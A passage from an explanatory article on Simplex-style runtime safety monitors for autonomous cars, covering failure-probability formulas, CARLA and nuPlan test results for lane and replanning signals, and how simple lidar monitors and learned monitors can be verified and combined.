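| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) | 56% |
| No safety layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) | 92% |

The added risk arises when, for example, a wrong boundary places an obstacle in the next lane when it is in the car's own. The car would then coast towards it instead of braking. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, which is true only if *f*₃ is small or the two functions rarely fail together. In their tests, one network, TransFuser++, produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could affect both even though neither output feeds into the other.

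The researchers tested the lane information in CARLA, with ten runs for each combination of design and obstacle position. There was no other traffic, and they made the learned software ignore the obstacle by replaying the actions it had taken on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
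| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. The lane information made the car more useful there, though the car took about 15 seconds to complete a route, compared with 10.5 seconds using the learned software alone. The collision figures add little to the proof, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

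TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so the researchers tested requests for a new plan in a different simulator, nuPlan. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%), because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. No test used both directions of communication in one car.

### Who checks the monitor

Engineers also have to check a simple monitor, and Sha lists three properties to verify. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the fallback, both must run on time, and the fallback must work despite every fault the design is supposed to tolerate. If a neural network and its monitor share a processor, for example, an overload could delay both. Perception Simplex assumes timely, lossless communication and leaves how to achieve this to other work.

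*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes monitors that range from a comparison of two distance sensors to a complex set of equations and constraints. The simpler ones are easier to verify but detect fewer kinds of hazard. A lidar monitor like the one in Perception Simplex cannot detect a red light or predict that a pedestrian will step off the kerb. A learned monitor might do both, but engineers would need evidence of how well it detects the monitored model's failures, and new evidence whenever they retrained either network. Adding a third network to check the monitor would only create another component to verify.

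Suppose that a model mishandles 100 hazards, 40 of which are large stationary obstacles in clear air. A verified lidar monitor is guaranteed to catch those 40 but may catch none of the others. A learned monitor that catches 40% of the hazards the model mishandles also catches 40, but nobody can predict which ones. If it catches 40% of the 60 hazards that the lidar monitor isn't guaranteed to catch, or 24, the two monitors together catch at least 64.

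Whether the guarantee holds depends on how the designer connects the learned monitor to the lidar monitor. If the learned monitor can only request additional braking, its mistakes reduce availability and may cause rear-end collisions, but the lidar monitor will still stop the car for the 40 obstacles. If the learned monitor can also cancel braking, a single wrong output may let the car hit one of those obstacles.
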